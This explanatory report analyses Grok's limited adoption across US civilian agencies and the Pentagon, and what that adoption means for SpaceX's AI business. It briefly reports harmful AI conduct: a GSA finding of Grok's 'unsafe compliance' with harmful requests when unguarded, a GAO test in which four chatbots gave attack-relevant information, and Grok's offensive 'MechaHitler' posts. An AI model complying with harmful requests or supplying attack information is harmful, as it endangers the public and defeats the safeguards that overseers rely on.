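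GSA staff were less comfortable with Grok than the agency's announcements suggested. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) describes an internal GSA report that found "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning Grok was too willing to follow harmful requests when it ran without added protections. The concerns reached Ed Forst, the head of GSA, according to a summary in Futurism. GSA official Josh Gruenbaum responded that the agency had comprehensively reviewed Grok and would keep it "on schedule", meaning on GSA's list of approved purchases.

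Grok shares some of its dangers with other chatbots. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports a Government Accountability Office finding, published in November 2026, that all four chatbots gave its testers information that could help someone carry out an attack.

### Whether the objections explain the low use

The best evidence that a civilian agency held Grok back over safety comes from people familiar with the matter, who told the Journal that GSA had kept the model off USAi, its shared service, largely for that reason. Officials had recently received instructions to add xAI's logo to the USAi site, but in February 2026 visitors still could not use Grok there.

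The coalition probably did not cause this, since GSA seems to have developed similar concerns through its own tests. GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, told FedScoop in August 2025, before the first letter, that a safety team was evaluating Grok 3 and Grok 4.

Keeping Grok off USAi must have lost it some potential users, but it may have had little effect on the count in the inventory, because the inventory does not necessarily show whose models a shared service runs on.

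The July posts may have lowered the count by delaying the sale. If Wired's sources were right and xAI would otherwise have signed in August, the delay left agencies 88 days to buy Grok before the reporting deadline, about six weeks fewer than they would have had. Even so, six more weeks would hardly have closed the gap with OpenAI.

The image scandal broke in the last days of December, after agencies' reports were due on the 22nd, so it cannot explain much of the low count for 2025. Some agencies still moved towards Grok afterwards. About a month after the third letter, OPM listed the chatbot and Treasury confirmed its test, and the Agriculture Department's sponsorship followed in April.

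No civilian department has publicly cited Grok's offensive outputs as its reason for declining it, so for most agencies any link between the scandals and low use is an inference. The inference is reasonable, because a manager with several chatbots to choose from has little reason to pick one they might have to defend to Congress. But the insiders Satter and Alper interviewed for Reuters cited unmet requirements and better rival products, and the Energy Department's chief information officer cited weak demand. Employees' distaste for Grok could explain the weak demand, though she did not say so.

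People familiar with the matter told the Journal that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office declined to pursue any use of Grok during the Biden administration, citing weak guardrails and the difficulty of tracing its training data. That decision came before any of the incidents in the letters, and the inventory would not have recorded it.

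## Grok at the Pentagon

The inventory leaves out the Defense Department, whose workforce of more than 3 million is far larger than any civilian agency's. Evidence about Grok there comes from official announcements, press reports and letters from members of Congress. These often blur the difference between a contract that lets the department buy from xAI, staff access to Grok for work, and staff use of it. xAI won its first contract in July 2025, but Grok did not reach the department's main AI website until 31 August 2026. There are still no public figures for how many people there use it.

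### The $200 million ceiling

On 14 July 2025 the department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) announced agreements with xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, although OpenAI had won its award a month earlier. Each agreement had a "ceiling" of $200 million, the most the department could spend under it (CDAO, 2025). Spending would reach that amount only if the department took up every option for further work, which "isn't guaranteed" (Breaking Defense, 2025). Even so, each is often described as a $200 million contract, and Reuters referred to "a $200 million deal with xAI". Neither the department nor xAI appears to have disclosed how much the government has paid.

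The companies were to develop "agentic" systems, in which AI carries out a series of steps instead of answering one question at a time. The department did not say which missions these systems would support (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The Decoder reported that the work would run for two years under prototype agreements, a flexible type of contract outside the standard procurement rules.

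All four companies received the same ceiling, so the award does not show that the Pentagon preferred Grok to its rivals. It does show that CDAO had changed its position on xAI, since the office had reportedly declined to pursue any use of Grok under the Biden administration. CDAO signed the agreement about a week after the "MechaHitler" posts. xAI used the occasion to launch a government division and promised custom models for classified settings, according to *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025).

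### Eight months from agreement to access

The department opened GenAI.mil, its internal website for commercial AI models, on 9 December 2025. CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) announced Google's Gemini as the first model on the site. ("Department of War" is the name President Trump gave the Defense Department by executive order, though only Congress can change it officially.)

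Later that month the department signed an agreement to add Grok. It planned to begin in "early 2026" and promised staff "real-time global insights" from Musk's social network, X, according to the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the addition again early in the new year.

In February 2026, staff could use only Gemini on GenAI.mil, and Grok and ChatGPT were both more than six months away. Some reporters took the announcements to mean that Grok was already on the site. Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026), published that month, described ChatGPT as joining "xAI's Grok and Google Gemini" there. Reuters mentioned Hegseth's announcement in its May article without noting that Grok was not yet available.

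### Classified networks

xAI's agreements for classified work followed a similar course. In February 2026 the company reached a deal for the use of Grok in classified systems, Axios reported. Early the next month, *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a New York Times explainer, noted that the Pentagon was not yet using the models of xAI, Google or OpenAI on those systems. Anthropic had got there first through a partnership with Palantir, a data analytics company that already had approval for classified work.

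On 1 May the department announced a broader set of agreements with SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the start-up Reflection. Reuters counted these seven companies, but the department added an eighth, Oracle, a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives the purpose as "lawful operational use", the kind of broad wording that Anthropic had refused to accept.

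A company could be on this list without anyone in the military using its model. In a July letter to Hegseth about the agreements, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, pointed out that Reflection had not yet publicly released a model. Grok was a finished product, but the department has not published whether Grok is running on classified networks yet or what it does there.

### The DARPA account

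The only public account of what Pentagon staff thought of Grok comes from an unnamed person whom Reuters described as a Pentagon source with direct knowledge of the matter. He said many staff preferred competitors' tools. At the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, he said people used Gemini for engineering analysis, preferred Claude for coding, writing and research, and also used OpenAI's products. He said they generally did not use Grok, which he called "just not the best model out there". Neither the Pentagon nor DARPA responded to Reuters' requests for comment.

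The source's description of DARPA is fairly credible because it specifies which tool people used for which task, and someone close to the work could easily know this. His remark about staff in general is much weaker evidence, because no one person can observe the habits of 3 million people, and "many" could mean a small fraction of them. DARPA is also unusual within the department. Engineers who compare models on hard technical problems may want something different from a clerk who needs help with a travel form.

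Reuters published the account on 21 May, more than three months before Grok arrived on GenAI.mil, so most Pentagon staff could not yet choose it there. ChatGPT and Claude were not on the site either, but DARPA's staff were using OpenAI's products and Claude, so they must have had other ways to get them. CDAO had listed several in 2025, including an Army service that offered a range of language models and data systems with AI models built in.

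Reuters' article does not make clear whether DARPA's staff passed over Grok or never had a real choice because it was not available to them in the same way. The source's low opinion of the model suggests that he, at least, did not see access as the main problem. His account also fits the weak demand for Grok at the Energy Department.

### Impact Level 5 and the August launch

Grok and ChatGPT went live on GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026. The Department of War calls its version "Starshield AI's Grok for Government", after the brand SpaceX uses for its government business. The department suggested that purchasing staff could use Grok for market research and logistics staff could use it to manage supply chains. Users can switch between faster and more thorough reasoning modes, keep long-running projects in one place and save "playbooks" for tasks they repeat. The department did not mention the data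 from X that it had promised in December.

Both chatbots had cleared Impact Level 5. The Defense Department uses Impact Levels to grade cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold, and Level 5 is the highest for unclassified data, as Vincent explained. It covers "controlled unclassified information", such as personnel files or some technical drawings, which the government must protect even though it is not secret. Levels 6 and 7 are for the classified networks covered by the May agreements. An officer could therefore ask Grok on GenAI.mil to summarise a sensitive but unclassified supply plan, but not a secret one.

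The Level 5 accreditation is the best public evidence so far that Grok can meet a demanding federal security standard. It weakens the suggestion by Egnyte's chief executive that Grok lacks the security agencies need, but it does not replace the unfinished FedRAMP review or show that Grok's answers are accurate or unbiased.

It is less clear what happens to the data that staff enter into Grok. Fortune (2026) reported that the military version of ChatGPT keeps data within its own environment and that OpenAI does not train models on that data. The department made no similar statement about Grok in its launch announcement. xAI's contract may well contain the same restriction, but the terms are not public.

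### Two million users and three chatbots

GenAI.mil has grown quickly, but the department's figures cover the whole site.

| Date in 2026 | Reported figure | What it counts | Chatbots on the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 1.1 million | Unique users since launch | Gemini |
| May | 1.3 million | Users, who had sent more than 57 million prompts | Gemini |
| Late June | More than 1.6 million | People who had ever used the site | Gemini |
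| 31 August | More than 1.7 million | Unique users before Grok and ChatGPT joined | Gemini |
| 24 September | More than 2 million | Users in a single week | Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok |

Until September these figures were running totals, so they include anyone who tried the site even once. Some reports overlooked this. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) gave the June figure as the number of personnel using the site. Three days later, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) called them "daily users". That is hard to believe, because later that month CDAO (2026) put the number of people who had ever used GenAI.mil at 1.6 million.

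The number of prompts also suggests much lighter use. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users by late May. That is an average of about 44 per user since December, or roughly two a week, though use must have varied widely from person to person.

The September figure is more impressive because it covers a single week. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed it to the Pentagon's top AI official. Growth had nearly stopped over the summer. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported almost 1.7 million at the start of July, and the total was only slightly higher when Grok and ChatGPT arrived two months later. If the department counted individuals the same way each time, at least 200,000 people then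 used the site for the first time in less than four weeks.

The new chatbots may be the reason, but they launched on the same day, so their effects cannot be separated. ChatGPT is the more likely cause because it was already much more widely used across the civilian government. Other causes, such as new training or orders from commanders, are also possible.

No breakdown of users by chatbot appears to have become public by early December. The department's published figures are consistent with 1% of September's weekly users having opened Grok, which would be 20,000 people, or with a third having done so, which would be almost 670,000. Even 20,000 people would probably be the largest known group of Grok users in the federal government.

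### Whether the launch changes the Reuters finding

The launch does not change Reuters' count of civilian entries, but it affects the article's broader claim that Grok had been a "flop" with the US government. When Reuters made that claim, the government's largest workforce could not yet open Grok on its main AI site, so low use there would have shown little about whether military staff liked it.

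Since 31 August, Pentagon staff have been able to choose among three chatbots on GenAI.mil. For all three, the department has already dealt with the purchasing, security reviews and technical work that slow civilian agencies down. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* told staff that they could now get "a first, second and third opinion".

This makes GenAI.mil usage a better measure of demand for Grok than the inventory, even though users had almost nine months to get used to Gemini first. ChatGPT would be the fairest comparison, because it joined on the same day with the same security clearance. Procurement could not easily explain a large gap between the two in the department's usage logs. Until the department releases those figures, the launch shows only that Grok is much more widely available.

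### Questions from Congress

Members of Congress have asked about military AI several times in 2026, mostly about its dangers rather than how many people use each product.

Warren (2026) came closest to asking about the choice between models. In her letter of 6 July, she asked Hegseth for the full terms of the eight classified agreements and an explanation of how they differed from xAI's February deal. She also asked how the department chooses a model for a particular job and what tests it runs to compare the accuracy of different companies' models. Her main concerns were mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and harm to civilians. She complained that the only evidence of success the department had cited was how much it used AI. Answers to her questions about testing could show whether military specialists outside DARPA also rate Grok below its rivals.

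The October House letter is more about the president than the Pentagon. Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the judiciary and oversight committees, wrote to Trump after press reports that he had "spent hours" talking to Grok during an Oval Office meeting with Musk in December 2025. Trump had reportedly asked it how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Raskin and Garcia argued that the law requires the White House to keep such exchanges as presidential records. They asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November on how the White House stores them, who can see the data and which contracts cover the chatbots.

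They also raised two military incidents in which they suspected AI had played a part: a strike on an Iranian elementary school that killed 123 children, and a near miss in which US forces prepared to intercept a misidentified ship. *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) does not connect Grok to either incident. If the reports about the Oval Office are right, Grok's most consequential federal use may have been in a conversation that neither the civilian inventory nor GenAI.mil's user counts would record.

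## What federal use says about Grok's business prospects

Reuters published its count three weeks before SpaceX first sold shares to the public, and presented it as a warning to investors. SpaceX was seeking a valuation of about $1.75 trillion, roughly 94 times its 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion. Most of that revenue came from Starlink, its satellite internet service, but the company told investors that its largest opportunity by far was in AI.

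Investors who accept a valuation that high are assuming that SpaceX's AI business will become enormous. SpaceX expects most of the money in AI to come from organisations, so it needs large ones to buy Grok. The US government is one of the largest, and its civilian agencies hardly used Grok even at 42 cents per agency. Other large organisations may therefore turn it down too, especially at full price. Vineet Jain, the chief executive of Egnyte, told Reuters that the government's lack of enthusiasm was a "canary in the coal mine".

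Two of these steps are doubtful. SpaceX can make money from AI without selling Grok, and federal agencies do not buy software the way companies do.

### The market SpaceX described

Reuters described $26.5 trillion as the value SpaceX put on building AI for large organisations. In SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the share sale, that figure covers all of AI: $22.7 trillion (86%) for business applications, $2.4 trillion for computing infrastructure, $760 billion for consumer subscriptions and $600 billion for digital advertising.

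SpaceX took the $22.7 trillion from an outside estimate of the entire digital economy in 2026, which counts internet connections, devices, blockchain and robotics as well as AI. That is far too broad for a forecast of spending on AI software. One analyst told Fortune (2026) he had "absolutely no idea" how SpaceX had arrived at its total. SpaceX explains its method in the prospectus, but the explanation makes the number less convincing. Three entries in a federal inventory are not evidence for or against an estimate this loose.

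SpaceX also made a narrower claim that can be checked against federal records. It told investors that its "existing government relationships" and its record as a large contractor were a "structural advantage" as governments bought more AI. The relationships are real. In 2025 SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy national security launches and all five of NASA's crew and cargo missions to the International Space Station. If these relationships helped to sell chatbots, Grok should have had some visible lead over rivals without a launch business. Instead, it came last of the four product groups that Reuters counted. Grok's late start accounts for part of this, but good government relationships should have shortened the delay.

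### What Netskope recorded

Reuters also had evidence about corporate use from Netskope, which makes software that businesses use to monitor and control their employees' web traffic. In 2025 Netskope reported that Grok had "failed to gain significant traction" in corporate environments. In 2026 it gave Reuters updated figures showing that 2 in every 1,000 enterprise users used Grok, down from a peak of 5. Those users spent less than half as much time with Grok as ChatGPT users spent with ChatGPT.

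Netskope can see which AI services people connect to through the networks and devices its customers monitor. Its sample is large, with thousands of corporate customers, but companies that pay for this monitoring are probably stricter about AI than most. Some may block Grok altogether, in which case low use would reflect a security department's decision more than employees' preferences. Netskope would also tend to miss Grok use on personal phones, and it may not recognise Grok when a company has built the model into its own software or an employee opens it inside X.

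These gaps make the fall from 5 to 2 more informative than the level. A late start can explain a small share, but that share should rise as more companies approve the product, and Grok's fell by 60%. More companies may have begun blocking Grok after its scandals, but Reuters did not report when its share peaked, so the timing can't show whether that caused the fall.

Restrictions are a poor explanation for the difference in time spent, because that figure covers only people who could open Grok and chose to. Employers could still account for some of the difference, since a worker whose company pays for ChatGPT and connects it to office files has a reason to use it for longer.

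Ray Canzanese, a Netskope executive, told Reuters that Grok "is just not going to enter the mainstream for corporate America". His data show only that it had not done so by spring 2026. Since then, SpaceX has released a new model, Grok 4.5, and bought a popular coding tool.

Netskope's figures support the warning to investors better than the inventory does, because they concern the customers SpaceX most needs. Jain's canary is a slightly odd image, because a canary gives early warning and Netskope had reported Grok's weakness among companies before agencies published their 2025 inventories.

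### How far agencies resemble other customers

Federal licences could never have done much to justify a $1.75 trillion valuation directly. At 42 cents an agency, they bring in almost nothing. SpaceX assumes a price of $30 a month for its SuperGrok plan in high-income countries. Even 3.5 million subscriptions at that price, more than one for every civilian federal employee, would bring in $1.26 billion a year, less than 7% of the company's 2025 revenue. The Pentagon agreement has a ceiling of $200 million, about 1% of that revenue.

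Federal use therefore matters to investors mainly as a sign of what other customers will do, but many of the reasons for the low count apply only to government. Private companies do not need FedRAMP authorisation and can start a trial without waiting for GSA to negotiate a price. They also had longer than the agencies' 88 days to decide.

Other reasons for Grok's low federal use also apply to private companies. Many companies already pay for Microsoft's office software, so Copilot has the same head start with them as with agencies. The Energy Department's chief information officer saw little demand for Grok among her staff, and the Pentagon source who spoke to Reuters said DARPA's engineers preferred other models. Scientists and engineers in private companies do similar work and might well make the same choice. These accounts of what people wanted are better evidence about Grok's commercial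 prospects than the count of three, although they come from only two organisations.

A large government customer can also reassure cautious buyers, and xAI cannot yet point to one among the civilian departments. Jain said that "without government validation" the $1.75 trillion looked more like a "high ceiling" than a floor. But a bank deciding whether to trust Grok with its data would probably learn more from xAI's security documents than from the number of agencies that use Grok to draft memos.

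### The share sale

The Reuters article did not deter investors. SpaceX went public on 12 June at $135 a share, the price it had announced after the article appeared. At that price, the 555.6 million shares it planned to sell would raise $75 billion.

The shares peaked at $211 within days and then lost roughly half their value, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) gives a closing price of $125.33 on 4 August, below the offer price. The shares seem to have recovered by October. In *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, Gerut (2026) valued Musk's offer of a share for each of about 72 million American children at $10.5 billion, which implies a price of about $146.

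SpaceX's share price is a poor test of the Reuters argument because it reflects investors' views of rockets, Starlink, computing and Musk, and Grok is only a small part of that. When the shares fell in August, Fortune attributed the drop to impatience with heavy spending. The company's AI results are a more direct test.

### Where the AI money came from

| Period | AI revenue | AI operating result |
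|---|---|---|
| 2025, full year | $3.20 billion | Loss of $6.36 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $0.82 billion | Loss of $2.47 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $2.56 billion | Loss of $1.26 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $7.56 billion | Profit of about $0.4 billion, combined with the space segment |

The last figure is SpaceX's $2.79 billion operating profit minus the $2.37 billion that its Starlink segment earned. The AI segment, which SpaceX now calls "Super Intelligence", was therefore probably close to breaking even or making a profit. Operating results leave out most of the cost of new data centres in the year SpaceX builds them. In the first nine months of 2026, the company spent about $40 billion on capital investments in AI and took in $10.9 billion of AI revenue.

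Within months of the Reuters article, SpaceX's AI revenue was no longer small, but very little of the growth seems to have come from Grok. SpaceX has been renting its computers to other AI companies, including two of Grok's main competitors.

The segment's revenue includes advertising on X, subscriptions to X and payments for its data, so it has never been a measure of Grok's sales. *Financial Review* (2026), an unofficial analysis of SpaceX's accounts, splits the 2025 total into $1.84 billion of advertising and $1.36 billion of everything else, which add up to the total in the prospectus. Grok's sales in 2025 must have been below $1.36 billion, and perhaps far below, because SpaceX reports Grok and X subscriptions together.

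The segment began earning revenue from rented computing in the second quarter of 2026. Cloud agreements brought in $1.6 billion of its $2.56 billion that quarter, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*, from The Next Web, says the AI money came "almost entirely" from renting out processors. That overstates the share of total revenue from cloud agreements, which was about 63%, but it is nearly right for the growth. Revenue rose by about $1.8 billion from a year earlier, and cloud agreements account for almost 90% of the increase. Everything else, including Grok, brought in about $0.96 billion, compared with $0.82 billion for the whole segment in the previous quarter.

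Third-quarter revenue is harder to divide by source. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) gives $538 million for advertising and $7.02 billion for "solutions and infrastructure", which combines rented computing with subscriptions and software. SpaceX attributed the growth mainly to new cloud agreements, its purchase of the coding tool Cursor and greater adoption of Grok, but Grok's contribution could be anything from trivial to substantial.

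Anthropic's payments give a rough limit on Grok's revenue. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* puts them at $15 billion a year until May 2029, or $3.75 billion a quarter. If Anthropic, which makes Claude, paid at that rate throughout the third quarter, it provided about half of SpaceX's AI revenue. That would leave about $3.3 billion from Google's computing, Cursor, X subscriptions, data and Grok combined, so Grok would have brought in less than Anthropic did.

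### Spare computers

Cory Johnson, a market strategist at Epistrophy Capital Research, thinks SpaceX has computing power to rent out because Grok has not impressed customers. He considers renting it out a welcome source of income in the short run but a weaker business in the long run, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026). Morningstar similarly argues that if Grok protected SpaceX from competitors, Anthropic would be the last company SpaceX would let rent the servers that train it.

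Spare capacity does not prove that Grok failed. SpaceX's computing capacity more than tripled in a year, from 0.4 to 1.4 gigawatts, and a company can easily add capacity faster than demand for its product grows. SpaceX had also told investors before the share sale that it planned to rent out some capacity. Still, it would be unlikely to commit so much to a direct competitor for three years if Grok were short of computing power.

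This success covers only a small part of what SpaceX promised. Infrastructure makes up 9% of its $26.5 trillion market, while business applications make up 86%. *SpaceX postQ* (Patra and Kapadia, 2026) reports that management expects cloud services to contribute most to near-term growth. The federal and Netskope figures are relevant to business software, where SpaceX's sales are still mostly hoped for.

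Cursor may be SpaceX's best route into that market. SpaceX agreed to pay $60 billion for it, many times what Grok could have earned in 2025. Programmers already use Cursor at work, so SpaceX gained business customers without persuading them to choose Grok. SpaceX also expects the collaboration to improve Grok.

### Musk's comparison with Claude

International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Musk said Grok 4.8, which xAI had not yet released, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Because Musk has an interest in praising Grok, the admission is more credible than the same comment from a competitor. It is in some tension with the prospectus, which calls Grok "one of the world's most advanced frontier models", though a model can fit that description and still trail the leader.

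His remark does little to explain why agencies passed over Grok in 2025, because they were looking at a much earlier version. Organisations also don't always need the best model. Copilot is probably popular at OPM more because it is part of Microsoft's office software than because of its rank on difficult tests. Quality matters more in programming and research, where users notice mistakes quickly and companies pay for heavy use.

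Musk also predicted that the next major version, Grok 5, would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months, or by about 10 February 2027. This forecast deserves less weight than his admission because it serves his interests. Anthropic may also have released a better model by then. If he is right, agencies will have only a few weeks to try Grok 5 before the 42-cent offer ends in March.
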